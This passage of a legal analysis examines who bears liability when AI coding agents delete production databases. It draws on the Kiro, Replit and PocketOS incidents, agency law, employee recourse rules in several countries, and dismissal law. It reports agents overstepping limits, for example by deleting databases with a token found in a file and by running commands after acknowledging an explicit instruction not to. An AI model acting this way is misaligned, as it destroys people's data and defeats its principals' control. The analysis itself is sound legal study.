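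### How far "user error" explains the deletions

Amazon's point about permissions is sound, because a narrower role would have kept Cost Explorer running. PocketOS would not have lost its database if nobody had left that token where the coding agent could find it.

People also make these mistakes without an agent. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had two volumes attached to one database and tried to remove the spare. The customer used the same volumeDelete operation but deleted the volume with the production data instead, according to the forum post *Postgress volume lost* (2026). This supports Amazon's statement that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action".

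Gizmodo replied that although a person could have made the same error, it was Kiro that made it. That is fair, but a single outage can't show whether coding agents are more dangerous than people. That would require comparing how often each causes such damage when given the same access and similar work. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

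Abdelwahab argues that someone who types a command knows why, whereas a coding agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. Railway had an interest in shifting attention to the coding agent, but the PocketOS deletion fits his description. An engineer may hold an overly broad role for years and never use most of it, while a coding agent may try any permission that seems to help it finish. The same misconfigured role is therefore more dangerous when a coding agent can use it.

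Amazon's explanation that the engineer had a broad role accounts for why the system accepted the deletion, but not for why Kiro, which asks for authorisation by default, went ahead with it. The engineer may have approved the step or changed the setting earlier. One AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the AI resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody reviewed each step, but Amazon's public statements do not establish what happened.

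The word "user" is ambiguous. Tool vendors use it for the customer, which may be a company with thousands of staff, while that company's managers use it for the person who was logged in. An engineer who is "using a role with broader permissions than expected" did not necessarily create the role, and may not have known everything it allowed. Amazon responded with staff training and mandatory peer review for production access, and an employer has to organise peer review. If the developer in variant B faced dismissal, whether they had set up the broad role or only held it would be central to the defence.

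Adversa AI, another security vendor, examined nine public cases of data destruction by coding agents and concluded that "maybe half of them" happened because users had switched off the guardrails. In one of the others, the coding agent acknowledged the user's instruction "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and then ran more commands. Crane's post also mentions this incident and says that a member of Cursor's team publicly admitted a critical bug in the mode that should have prevented it. By Cursor's own account, then, the incident was not user error.

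Product design matters even when nothing malfunctions. Better prompting would not have given Lemkin's app a separate database, and Crane could not have added an undo period to Railway's API. Only Replit and Railway could make those changes, and both announced them within days. US federal courts generally do not accept later safety improvements as proof of negligence or a defect, but the improvements show what was technically feasible. Railway already had a 48-hour undo period on its website.

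The Daily WTF defends Railway on one point, which is that most cloud hosts don't ask for confirmation when a program sends a deletion request with a valid token. They treat the token as proof that the customer meant it. Many companies rely on this for automated overnight jobs, which a confirmation request would stop. A delay before the data is permanently deleted avoids most of this problem, since the job can continue while the customer has time to notice a mistake.

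## Agency law and the employer's liability

A cloud host accepts a valid token as enough to show that the customer wanted the deletion, but a court has to decide whose act it was. In the United States, courts decide this largely under agency law, which judges developed case by case. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, summarises that law in its Restatement, which courts often follow although it does not bind them.

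### Why a coding agent is not a legal agent

Legal agency requires two persons. Under § 1.01 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person (the principal) shows that another (the legal agent) is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other agrees. The legal agent then owes the principal a duty of loyalty.

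A coding agent is not a person in this sense, because it cannot hold rights or owe duties. According to Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a comment to § 1.04 rules out software as either a principal or a legal agent. The comment classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", along with animals and inanimate objects. Its notes cite an armed robbery case in which a dog counted as a dangerous weapon.

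Powell argues that the Restatement's comment leaves room for change because it describes programs "at present". In Powell's view, the drafters had in mind software that follows fixed steps, whereas newer systems respond to events nobody planned for and deserve recognition as persons. But the Restatement's test is legal capacity, which software does not acquire by being clever. A corporation is a person because a statute gives it rights and duties. No American legislature has done this for a language model, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against it.

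Whether courts class a coding agent as a legal agent or an instrument affects the defenses available to its user. A principal can sometimes avoid a deal by proving that a human legal agent had no authority to make it. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of someone who may spend up to $100 on a delivery and spends $150. If that exceeds the person's authority, the person has to cover the extra $50. Nobody can collect $50 from a coding agent, but if courts classed it as a legal agent, its user could still deny responsibility by arguing that it had exceeded its authority. The user could not make that argument if courts classed it as an instrument.

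The developer, by contrast, is a legal agent of the company because they agreed to work for it and under its control. The company therefore acts through the developer, who uses the coding agent as an instrument.

Authority in agency law differs from a token's permissions. A legal agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. The token in the example permitted the deletion, but the developer had no reason to think that the company wanted to lose its production database. This lack of authority does not release the company, because authority mainly determines which promises bind a principal, and a separate rule covers damage.

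### Vicarious liability in the four variants

Under § 7.07 of the Restatement, an outsider who wants the company to pay for a developer's wrong has to establish three things:

1. The developer is an employee, meaning that the company controls how the work is done or has the right to. A freelancer often falls outside this definition.
2. The developer committed a tort. Here that would usually be negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.
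3. The developer was acting within the scope of employment. This covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

Vicarious liability appeals to the outsider because they do not have to prove that the company itself did anything wrong, and because companies usually have more money than their staff.

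The second requirement is the hardest to meet. A coding agent cannot commit a tort, so the outsider has to find a person who was careless.

Suppose the production database held bookings for a small hotel that bought the service through a reseller and has no contract with the company. The hotel loses money and sues. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so assume the court lets this one proceed.

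In variant A, the developer approved the deletion while doing assigned work, which satisfies the third requirement. The dispute would be about whether the approval was negligent. It probably was if the request named the production database. If the request named only a script with a harmless title, a reasonable developer might have approved it too, and then the hotel would have no tort by the developer to rely on.

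In variant B, the developer received no approval requests and may not have been careless. But someone at the company gave the coding agent an administrator role and switched off approvals. If that person was a manager or systems administrator, he or she is also an employee, and the hotel can base its claim on that employee's negligence instead.

In Variant C, another employee may also be responsible for having left a working token in a file. The hotel would have to show that a reasonable person would have expected harm from leaving it there. It could also argue that the developer should not have let the coding agent read folders that contained credentials. If the token had given access to another company's system, that company would be in the same position as the hotel.

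In Variant D, the company's ban on the tool is a weaker defense than it looks, because the developer was using the personal subscription to repair the company's test environment, and so was serving the employer's purpose. American courts have long held employers liable for work done in a forbidden way, since otherwise a company could avoid liability to outsiders by writing a rule. The company would have a better argument if the developer had been using its systems for a private project.

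English courts would probably reach the same result in variant D. They ask how closely the wrong is connected with the employee's job. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who published colleagues' payroll data out of a grudge. The connection is much closer when a developer breaks a rule to finish assigned work.

The outcome may differ under German law. Under section 831 of the Civil Code, a company is liable for unlawful damage by people it has put to work unless it proves that it chose and supervised them with proper care. A company that had banned personal subscriptions and checked that staff obeyed might therefore owe the hotel nothing in tort. It could not use this defence against its own customers, because under section 278 the fault of the people it uses to perform a contract counts as its own.

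### The company's own negligence and its own losses

A company can also be negligent itself, for example in how it selects, trains or supervises staff, or in the access it grants. This claim does not depend on a tort by the developer or on the scope of employment, but the outsider has to show what the company should have done differently. That is fairly easy in variant B, where a narrower role, a required approval or a separate account for production would have cost little compared with $600,000. In variant A, the hotel might point to a lack of training, or to a workflow with so many approval requests that nobody could read them properly.

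Both kinds of claim compensate outsiders. Neither helps a company that has damaged its own systems, because a company cannot owe damages to itself. Of the $600,000, the $150,000 spent on restoring data and the $200,000 in lost sales are the company's own losses. The $250,000 in customer credits goes to outsiders, but the company may owe it under its contracts even if every employee was careful. Vicarious liability therefore shifts none of the original loss away from the company, and claims like the hotel's would add to that loss.

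Agency law can even weaken the company's position if it sues the tool vendor for negligence, because the vendor can usually treat the developer's carelessness as the company's own. If a jury put 40% of the fault on the developer and 60% on the vendor, the company could recover at most $210,000 of its $350,000 loss, before any liability cap. In some states, it would recover nothing if its share of the fault reached half or slightly more. The company might have a recourse claim against the developer, but employment law restricts such claims.

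### Automated contracts and chatbots

Two legal sources come up often in discussions of AI agents, although neither concerns damage of this kind.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Section 14 provides that automated systems can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. Suppose the coding agent had ordered a larger server plan for $9,000 a year while repairing the test environment. The company could not avoid the bill merely because no human had placed the order. The Act calls such software an "electronic agent", but the official comments describe it as a tool of the person who uses it.

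A deletion creates no contract, and UETA has no rule on who was careless or who must pay for lost data. UETA might still help the cloud host if the company complained, because the host could reply that the deletion request came from the company's own tool and counted as the company's request.

The other source is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. A chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives" (quoted from the decision in Desai and Riedl, 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*). The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the claim remarkable,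 and held that the chatbot was simply part of the website. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The tribunal's reasoning is hard to fault but narrow. Moffatt won because the airline had been careless about the accuracy of a statement he relied on. Nobody relied on a statement when the coding agent deleted the database. The tribunal also did not have to divide responsibility between an employee, an employer and a vendor, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case is useful mainly against a company that tries to present its software as a separate party.

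In law, "agent" can also refer to the company behind the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday, a vendor of AI screening software, had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the corporation, which can be sued, and not its program.

### California's AB 316 and the "rogue AI" defence

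California has put part of the instrument rule into a statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording is wide enough to cover the employer, the tool vendor and the model developer.

AB 316 does not make any of them liable automatically. The hotel would still have to prove its claim, and the statute leaves other defences in place. In variant C, the company could use them as follows:

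- On causation, it could try to show that the hotel had lost the bookings for another reason, such as a fault in its own software.
- On foreseeability, it could argue that a reasonable company would not have expected a token for one purpose to be able to delete a database.
- On comparative fault, it could blame the tool vendor for the missing approval request and the cloud host for carrying out the deletion immediately. In California this would mainly affect how the defendants share the bill, because each can be liable to the victim for the full amount of a financial loss.

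Evidence that the coding agent behaved in a way nobody expected is relevant to foreseeability, so a defendant can still make much of the same argument on that issue. But the defendant can no longer treat the software's autonomy as a complete defense, and has to explain why its own precautions were reasonable.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, expressed a similar view at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026. He said he would resist "anthropomorphizing of these tools" and the idea that they "break loose". He said that when AI companies had announced that their systems escaped control, audit trails later showed that the systems "were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an AI agent to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* links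 to a video of the event, and Bolt's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) transcribes the longest passages.

The hammer comparison works best when the user asked for the harmful act. It fits the hypothetical incident badly because the developer asked the agent to repair something else. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the coding agent at PocketOS broke its written rules but stayed within the access its token gave it. Who counts as having used the tool then depends on whether one looks at the instruction, the token or the product's design.

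Ferguson's remarks are not law, as Brinsa also stresses. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices and would not decide how a company and its vendor share a loss. Ferguson's record also suggests limits to the liability he would support. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed a case against Rytr, an AI writing service, because he did not think a company was liable merely for selling a tool that others could use to deceive. Zweifel-Keegan nevertheless expects his emphasis on audit trails to create a de facto federal standard for detailed logs. That prediction seems premature, given that Ferguson was speaking on a stage, but good logs would help a company in any of these disputes.

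On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its AI agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case concerns a developer's own testing, so it may clarify what counts as an adequate safeguard more than it clarifies the liability of an employer whose staff use a finished product.

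### When nobody could foresee the act

The instrument rule identifies whose tool caused the harm. A negligence case also requires that the defendant could have foreseen the danger, because failing to prevent an unforeseeable danger is not careless. A coding agent is useful partly because it finds steps its user has not thought of, and some of those steps will be bad.

If a junior developer misreads a name and carelessly deletes the production database, the company is liable to outsiders even if it hired, trained and supervised the developer perfectly. If a coding agent makes the same mistake although everyone involved took reasonable care, no employee has committed a tort, so the company has nothing to be vicariously liable for. Replacing the developer with the agent therefore reduces the company's liability to outsiders without making them any safer.

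Blycha and colleagues reply that the law requires people to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. In one case they cite, *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (House of Lords, 1963), workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and that was enough for liability. By the same reasoning, a company can be liable even if it could not predict which command a coding agent would choose. Blycha and colleagues argue that published accidents have already put companies on notice that AI agents may exceed their instructions and do irreversible things.

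This argument is strong in the invented incident because, after the Replit and PocketOS incidents, a company can hardly call the deletion of a production database an unforeseeable kind of harm. But if the company took sensible precautions and the accident happened anyway, foreseeability alone does not make the company negligent.

Agency law gives a weaker answer when the accident is more unusual. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to speed up the home internet connection. Several AI systems from different companies work on it together. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The user could not reasonably have expected this, and some of the software involved no longer exists. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For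 Artificial Intelligence* also warns that a decision may not be traceable to any particular human, but it still holds the owner ultimately responsible.

Strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, would avoid the question of whether the damage was foreseeable. The company that deployed the coding agent would pay, much as it pays for harm caused by a careless employee. Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability as an open question and worry that companies could not manage or insure the risk without better ways to trace what AI agents do. A deletion under one developer's account can usually be traced, so that worry applies more where many companies' systems interact.

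### Proposals for new rules

Legal scholars disagree about how far agency law should change. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses it to identify problems that AI agents share with human agents. The user has less information than the agent about what it is doing, must leave it some discretion and cannot be sure that it serves the user's interests. The usual remedies may not work for AI agents. Bonuses and the threat of dismissal have no obvious equivalent for software, and people cannot easily monitor decisions that they cannot interpret and that happen very fast. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, took nine seconds. Kolt calls for new rules and technical systems built around inclusivity, visibility and liability.

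Desai and Riedl find these principles too general for engineers to apply and object that Kolt pays too little attention to outsiders. They would use agency law to identify harms, then prevent those harms with methods suited to software. Companies can use an API to limit what an AI agent does more reliably than they can use threats to limit what a person does. They can also train models to avoid conflicts of interest, which human legal agents have a duty to avoid.

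For a database deletion, this is probably the better place to start. A token that could not delete anything would have protected the company in variant A, whatever the developer clicked. The weakness is that an interface restrains a coding agent only if somebody has designed it to. In the PocketOS case, Railway's API accepted the deletion without a delay. A rule about liability may persuade the people who design these interfaces to build in restraints.

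In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal acts, at least where the stakes are high. The law would place duties on the agents themselves without giving them rights or full legal personality. In variant C, such a coding agent might refuse to use a token that nobody had given it. In the other variants it would have less basis for refusing, because a company may lawfully delete its own database and the mistake was about what the company wanted. Designing agents to refuse illegal acts also doesn't compensate anyone for data already lost.

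Arbel and colleagues accept that the law should connect every AI action to a human, but they doubt that this will be enough as AI agents work longer with less supervision. They propose the "A-corp", a corporation owned by people and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its acts would need a digital certificate identifying the A-corp and, through it, the owners.

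The certificate would deal with identification, and the A-corp's assets would provide the incentive. AI systems need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the systems running an A-corp would have a reason to avoid damages awards and to keep unreliable systems from using its certificate. Arbel and colleagues' argument requires the software to have fairly stable goals and to respond to losses, though they do not claim that it is conscious. It is doubtful that a coding agent that starts a session, repairs a test environment and stops meets those requirements.

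Desai and Riedl warn that legal personality for software could bring liability shields that companies might use to escape responsibility. If an A-corp with $20,000 in assets had deleted the database, the injured party could not recover the other $580,000 unless someone else was also liable. Arbel and colleagues would hold the human owners responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but that brings back the difficulty about foresight. A legal minimum for the A-corp's assets, or compulsory insurance, would protect outsiders better.

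Whether an A-corp would help the company in the example depends largely on who owned it. If the tool vendor did, the company would have another defendant to sue, though a cap might limit that defendant's liability. If the company owned the A-corp, any damages for the lost database would come from the company's own money.

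## What an employee can be made to pay or be dismissed for

A company that has compensated an outsider for a developer's carelessness may want to recover the money from the developer. It may also want the developer to pay for the company's own losses, such as the cost of restoring the data. English law allows both claims in principle.

In January 1949, a driver for the Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company reversed his lorry in a yard and injured his father, who worked with him. The father sued the company and won £1,600 and costs. The company's insurers paid, then sued the son in the company's name without asking the company. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage Co Ltd* (1957), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against the son. All the judges agreed that an employee owes the employer a contractual duty to take reasonable care at work. The son argued that his contract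 implied a promise to protect him through insurance, but he lost that point three to two.

LawTeacher, a study site for law students, still described the decision as good law in March 2026. A developer in England who carelessly approves the deletion of a production database therefore breaks the employment contract, and the company could in theory claim its whole loss from them. American agency law imposes a similar duty of care, though some states restrict what the employer can recover.

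The developer can also owe money directly to outsiders. Under vicarious liability, the injured hotel can sue the company as well as the developer. It would normally sue the company, but it might sue the developer if the company had gone bankrupt.

### Why employers rarely sue

The Lister decision alarmed trade unions, and the government asked a committee of civil servants to study it. Their report, the Ministry of Labour and National Service's *Lister v. The Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company Limited* (1959), found very few cases in which an employer had recovered such damages from an employee. The committee thought this was because reasonable employers accept that staff will sometimes make mistakes, and because after serious misconduct the employer has usually dismissed the person and sees no point in suing as well.

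The size of the sums also discourages employers from suing. The committee found one case in which a crane driver in Sunderland had to repay £110 at £1 a month, which would take more than nine years. If the developer in the example paid $2,000 a month, a quarter of their salary before tax, repaying $600,000 would take 25 years without interest. A lawsuit would draw attention to the company's own permissions and backups, and colleagues who heard about it might start hiding their mistakes.

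In 1953, British insurers agreed not to pursue an insured company's employees without the company's consent. But this "gentleman's agreement" covered only compensation for injured fellow employees, so it would not help a developer who had lost a database. The courts have restricted some other claims. In *Morris v Ford Motor Co.* (1973), a contractor that had agreed to cover Ford's liability for an accident tried to recover the money from Ford's careless employee, but the Court of Appeal refused to allow it.

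The committee recommended no change in the law because it did not expect employers to abuse their rights. That was a reasonable prediction, but English developers still have to rely on their employers' restraint. California and Germany give employees firmer protection.

### California's limits

Section 2802 of California's Labor Code requires employers to cover what employees necessarily spend or lose as a direct result of doing their jobs or following instructions. An employee who sues for the money and wins also recovers legal fees and interest, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a law firm's guide to the state's employment law. If the hotel sued the developer over an ordinary mistake at work, the company would probably have to pay. A recourse claim against the developer for the same mistake would be circular, because the company would owe the developer whatever it recovered.

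California's wage rules likewise bar an employer from deducting cash shortages, breakages or lost equipment from an employee's pay, or demanding repayment, unless it can show dishonesty, a wilful act or gross negligence. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, explains to its members that losses from simple negligence are part of the cost of doing business. These limits apply even if the employee agrees to the deductions in writing. HR Daily Advisor describes a case in which a California appeals court ordered the company Earl Scheib to repay deductions that an employee had authorised in writing.

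Gross negligence means a lack of even slight care, or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. Even if an employee was grossly negligent, deducting the money from their wages is risky. According to SHRM, an association for human resources staff, the state's labour standards agency has warned that such deductions may be unlawful. It is also unclear whether deleted data counts as "equipment". A company that thinks it can prove gross negligence would do better to sue under § 2865 of the Labor Code, which makes employees liable for a "culpable degree of negligence".

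### Germany's scale and France's test of intent

German courts link the employee's share of the loss to the degree of fault. The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) set out the scale in a 2007 judgment, which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces as *Schadensersatzanspruch einer Bank gegen einen Wertpapierhändler*:

- For the slightest negligence, the employee pays nothing.
- For ordinary negligence, the employer and the employee normally share the loss.
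- For gross negligence, the employee normally pays all of it, but a court may reduce the amount.
- For intentional damage, the employee pays all of it.

The Arbeitskammer des Saarlandes, a public body that represents employees in the state of Saarland, gives cutting a workpiece to the wrong measurements as an example of ordinary negligence. It says the employee would usually pay at most half of the loss. Courts also consider how dangerous the work was, the employee's pay and position, and whether the employer could have planned for the loss or insured against it.

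The 2007 case concerned a securities adviser at a bank who earned about €5,100 a month. A customer had ordered that his shares be sold automatically if the price fell to €20.20. The adviser did not enter the order, the price collapsed, and the bank had to compensate the customer. The courts found that he had deliberately not entered it, hoping the price would recover, but had not intended the loss. He had to pay the full €17,844 that the bank claimed, and the Federal Labour Court noted that this was only about three and a half months' pay.

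The result was very different for a cleaner at a medical practice who earned €320 a month. She tried to silence an alarm from an MRI scanner by pressing a red emergency button behind a plastic cover. This released the scanner's helium coolant and cost the practice €49,224. The court found gross negligence but reduced her liability to a year's pay, €3,840. The employment lawyer Maria Dimartino, who describes the case, explains that the Federal Labour Court rejects a fixed upper limit. Lower courts still often start from one month's pay for ordinary negligence and three months' pay for gross negligence, but must justify the figure in each case.

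France protects employees further. An employee generally owes the employer compensation only for *faute lourde*, which is misconduct intended to harm the employer. Knowingly breaking a rule is not enough, even if the damage is large. A French developer would therefore owe the company nothing in variant A or variant D unless they had intended to harm it.

### Variants A and D in money

If the request the developer approved in variant A named only "reset.sh", a California court would probably find simple negligence or no negligence, and the company would recover nothing. A German court might place the mistake at the bottom of the scale or slightly higher. Half of $600,000 is $300,000, more than three years' pay, so the court would probably order the developer to pay far less.

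If the request read "permanently delete the production database", the company could argue that the developer was grossly negligent. If it won that argument in California, the developer could in theory be liable for the whole loss. A German court could still reduce the amount, and would have a strong reason to do so because the loss equals 75 months of the developer's pay.

In variant D, the developer deliberately broke the ban on personal subscriptions but did not intend to lose the database. German courts assess fault for the breach and for the damage separately, so the developer would not be liable for intentional damage. The protection for employees would also still apply, because repairing the test environment was part of the job, and courts do not withdraw the protection merely because an employee did the job in a forbidden way. The closest precedent, the securities adviser's case, is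 not encouraging for the developer. But the adviser had ignored a customer's order meant to prevent exactly the loss that followed, whereas a ban on personal subscriptions may be meant to protect confidential data.

In California, the company would argue that using the forbidden tool was wilful. It could also argue that the loss was not a necessary part of the job, which would weaken the developer's protection under § 2802. The developer would reply that only opening the program was wilful and that the deletion was an accident.

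In both places, the company must also connect the breach to the loss. If the approved company version of the tool would have run the same command, using the forbidden personal version made no difference to the loss. The company can prove the connection more easily if its version would have asked for approval and the personal version did not.

The figures below are estimates. The German ones are based on the lower courts' starting points, with the year's pay from the cleaner's case as a higher figure.

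| Situation | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| A, request named only a script | $0 | $0 to about $8,000 |
| A, request named the production database | $0 for simple negligence; up to $600,000 for gross negligence | About $24,000 to $96,000 for gross negligence |
| D, forbidden subscription | Probably $0 if the breach did not cause the loss; otherwise depends on whether the developer acted wilfully or with gross negligence | Similar to the row above if the court finds gross negligence; less for ordinary negligence |

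Even $96,000 would cover only 16% of the loss. California protects employees better than Germany does after an ordinary mistake, but in the worst case it can treat them more harshly.

### What counts as careless use of a coding agent

Approving a command without reading it is common, even though it looks like an obvious lapse. An Amazon engineer told Fortune that people rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". A common habit can still be negligent, since a whole profession may be careless. But gross negligence is harder to prove when the habit is common, because German law defines it as ignoring what should have been obvious to anyone in the situation.

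German courts also consider what the individual employee could have recognised. A senior engineer who had run the production system for years would have less excuse for missing a database's name than a trainee in their first month. Under German law, the employer has to prove fault, and a log entry with the developer's name on it would not be enough.

Giving the coding agent wide access can also be careless, depending on who granted it. A reasonable colleague might criticise a developer who creates a token for the whole cloud account and leaves it in a project folder. That criticism doesn't apply to a developer who uses the role the company assigned, unless they knew the role was dangerous and had a practical way to avoid using it. A "don't ask again" rule falls between these cases, because the developer chose it but may not have understood that it also covered deletions.

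Ignoring a specific warning is the clearest sign of serious fault. The cleaner had to lift a cover to reach the red button, and the court thought this should have made her stop. An approval request on screen has a similar purpose, but a developer may click through sixty of them in a day, while the cleaner lifted only one cover. Clicking through a warning is much stronger evidence against the developer if it looked different from the routine requests and named the database.

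*Artificial Intelligence in German employment relationships* (2026), a legal handbook, lists insufficient review of AI decisions and disregard of company guidelines separately when it discusses employee liability. The distinction is useful because a developer can follow every company rule and still review a command badly, or use a forbidden tool and review everything carefully.

### The employer's share of the fault

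German law reduces an employer's claim if the employer's own fault contributed to the damage, and poor organisation can count as fault. The adviser cited high staff turnover and a lack of supervision in his defence. This failed because he could not show that he had been overworked or explain what the bank should have done differently. The court thought it would be impractical to have someone check every order.

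A developer could offer a better explanation, because narrower permissions, separate production access or a backup that the developer's account could not access would not have required constant supervision. The backup matters particularly to the amount, because its absence and a careless command both contribute to the $150,000 bill for restoring the data.

Pressure to use the tool also weakens the employer's case. Huber Araujo (2026), in *Arbeitsrechtliche Aspekte beim Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*, a sponsored article by a law firm associate, explains that German employers can generally order staff to use AI, even staff who dislike it. She also advises employers to train staff thoroughly. An employer that orders staff to use AI without training them will struggle to blame a developer for not understanding what an approval covered.

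Some employers push staff to use AI tools at their own expense. Analytics India Magazine reported an anonymous complaint that an Indian startup had made developers pay $20 a month for Cursor, then demanded proof that they had used it before it would consider repaying them. In California, § 2802 would normally require an employer to pay for a tool it had ordered staff to buy. Such practices also complicate variant D, because a personal subscription is evidence of disobedience only if the company had really forbidden it. Huber Araujo describes a Hamburg employer that encouraged staff to use ChatGPT through private accounts they paid for themselves.

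In *Lister*, Viscount Simonds treated it as long settled that English courts ignore insurance when deciding what one party owes another. German courts take insurance into account, but only if it protects the developer, so a policy that lets the insurer recover the money from the developer does not reduce what the developer owes.

### Dismissal

An employer that cannot recover any of a loss from a developer may still be able to dismiss them. CalChamber notes that even in California, a company may discipline an employee for a loss the company has to bear itself.

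Most American employees work at will, meaning the employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. The company could therefore dismiss the developer in all four variants, even variant B, where the company itself chose the dangerous settings. The main exceptions are discrimination, retaliation for protected acts such as certain reports of wrongdoing, and contracts or union agreements that require a good reason. Montana also requires good cause once an employee has completed a probationary period.

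In the UK, an employee who has worked for the employer long enough can challenge a dismissal as unfair. The employer needs a fair reason, such as misconduct or lack of capability, and must act reasonably in dismissing the employee for it. In a misconduct case, a tribunal considers whether the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief and carried out a reasonable investigation. Dismissing a developer based only on the cloud log would therefore be risky.

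The law firm DAC Beachcroft warns that a misconduct dismissal can be unfair if the employer relied on generative AI to assess the employee's guilt, and that the employer may have to disclose its prompts and the AI's answers to the tribunal.

One serious mistake can justify dismissal. In *Taylor v Alidair* (1978), the Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of an airline pilot after a single bad landing, because even a small lapse in that job could be disastrous. An employer might make the same argument about a developer with access to production, though the comparison is imperfect because a company can keep a backup of its database.

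UK employers will soon have more reason to be careful about dismissing employees. In January 2027, the period an employee must work before gaining protection from unfair dismissal falls from two years to six months, and the limit on compensation ends. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2026) predicts that these changes will add to the tribunals' backlog.

Germany's Dismissal Protection Act generally applies after six months in workplaces with more than ten employees. A dismissal for misconduct usually requires an earlier formal warning about similar behaviour. Dismissal without notice is harder to justify. The Federal Labour Court's decision *2 AZR 381/10* describes a two-stage test. A court first considers whether that kind of conduct could justify immediate dismissal at all, and then whether, in the circumstances, the employer could reasonably be expected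 to keep the employee on until the notice period ended.

The same court's *Fristlose Kündigung* (2010), known as the Emmely case, shows how much the second stage can matter. A supermarket had dismissed a cashier with about thirty years' service for cashing in two deposit receipts worth €1.30 that did not belong to her. The court accepted that even a tiny theft could justify immediate dismissal but found that a warning would have been enough. A developer with a long clean record who approved one misleading request would have a good argument that a warning was enough for them too. In variant D, the outcome would depend more on how clear the ban was and whether the developer had concealed the subscription.

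Employers also need to treat similar cases alike. If five colleagues had used the same forbidden subscription and their manager knew, the company would find it hard to defend dismissing only the one whose session caused damage. The size of the loss may explain a different penalty, but it doesn't make the rule any clearer or the developer any more disobedient. UK tribunals can treat inconsistent penalties as a sign that a dismissal was unfair if the cases are truly comparable. In the United States, a company that dismisses an older developer but only warns a younger one for the same mistake may face an age discrimination claim.

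### The developer dismissed in India

In February 2026, Indian news outlets reported that a startup had dismissed a developer over AI-generated code. NDTV's *Techie 'Promptly Fired' After AI-Generated Code Causes Production Issue* traces the story to an anonymous Reddit post by someone who claimed to be a colleague. Neither NDTV's report nor LatestLY's names the company or includes its version of events.

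According to the post, the developer had no internship experience and at first wrote code by hand. As deadlines tightened, he started using Cursor and understood the code only in "chunks". His manager merged some of the generated changes into the product after having an AI review them. At 11 one night the live system failed, and the team spent the next day finding the fault. The company dismissed him because this was his second bug in production.

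The colleague also described entire one-to-one meetings about their own low use of Cursor, although they had never missed a deadline. If the account is accurate, the company had pressed staff to use the tool, set the deadlines and approved the code. Many Reddit users called the developer a scapegoat. His earlier bug gives the company some defence, but a UK tribunal would still ask why it had dismissed the person who submitted the code and, apparently, not the manager who merged it.

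The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup*, an entry in its database of AI incidents, relies on news coverage and has an AI-generated summary, so it does not independently confirm the story. The facts also differ from the invented incident in one important way, because people had time to inspect the code before it reached the live system. They would have no such time if a coding agent deleted a database directly.

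### Court decisions on employees' AI errors

No published decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle whether an employer can dismiss an employee, or recover money from one, because a coding agent caused damage. Cases about AI and dismissal often concern other questions. HRD's *AI legal tool invents fake precedents in unfair dismissal claim* reports an Australian decision of January 2026 in which a former employee of Nuvei had prepared his case with an AI model he described as "legally trained". The precedents it invented were in his legal argument and had nothing to do with his work. Nuvei had dismissed him after he could not say when he could return to his job.

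The cleaner's case is closer, although it involved no AI. She was trying to help her employer when she operated a machine without training and set off a process she did not understand. A developer who approves an unfamiliar script is in a similar position, except that the employer may have told the developer to use the coding agent.

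## The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, is the main federal law on computer crime in the United States. Congress passed it in 1986 to combat hacking. Only prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, but some victims can bring civil claims, so a company that has lost data may use it to seek compensation.

### Four offences

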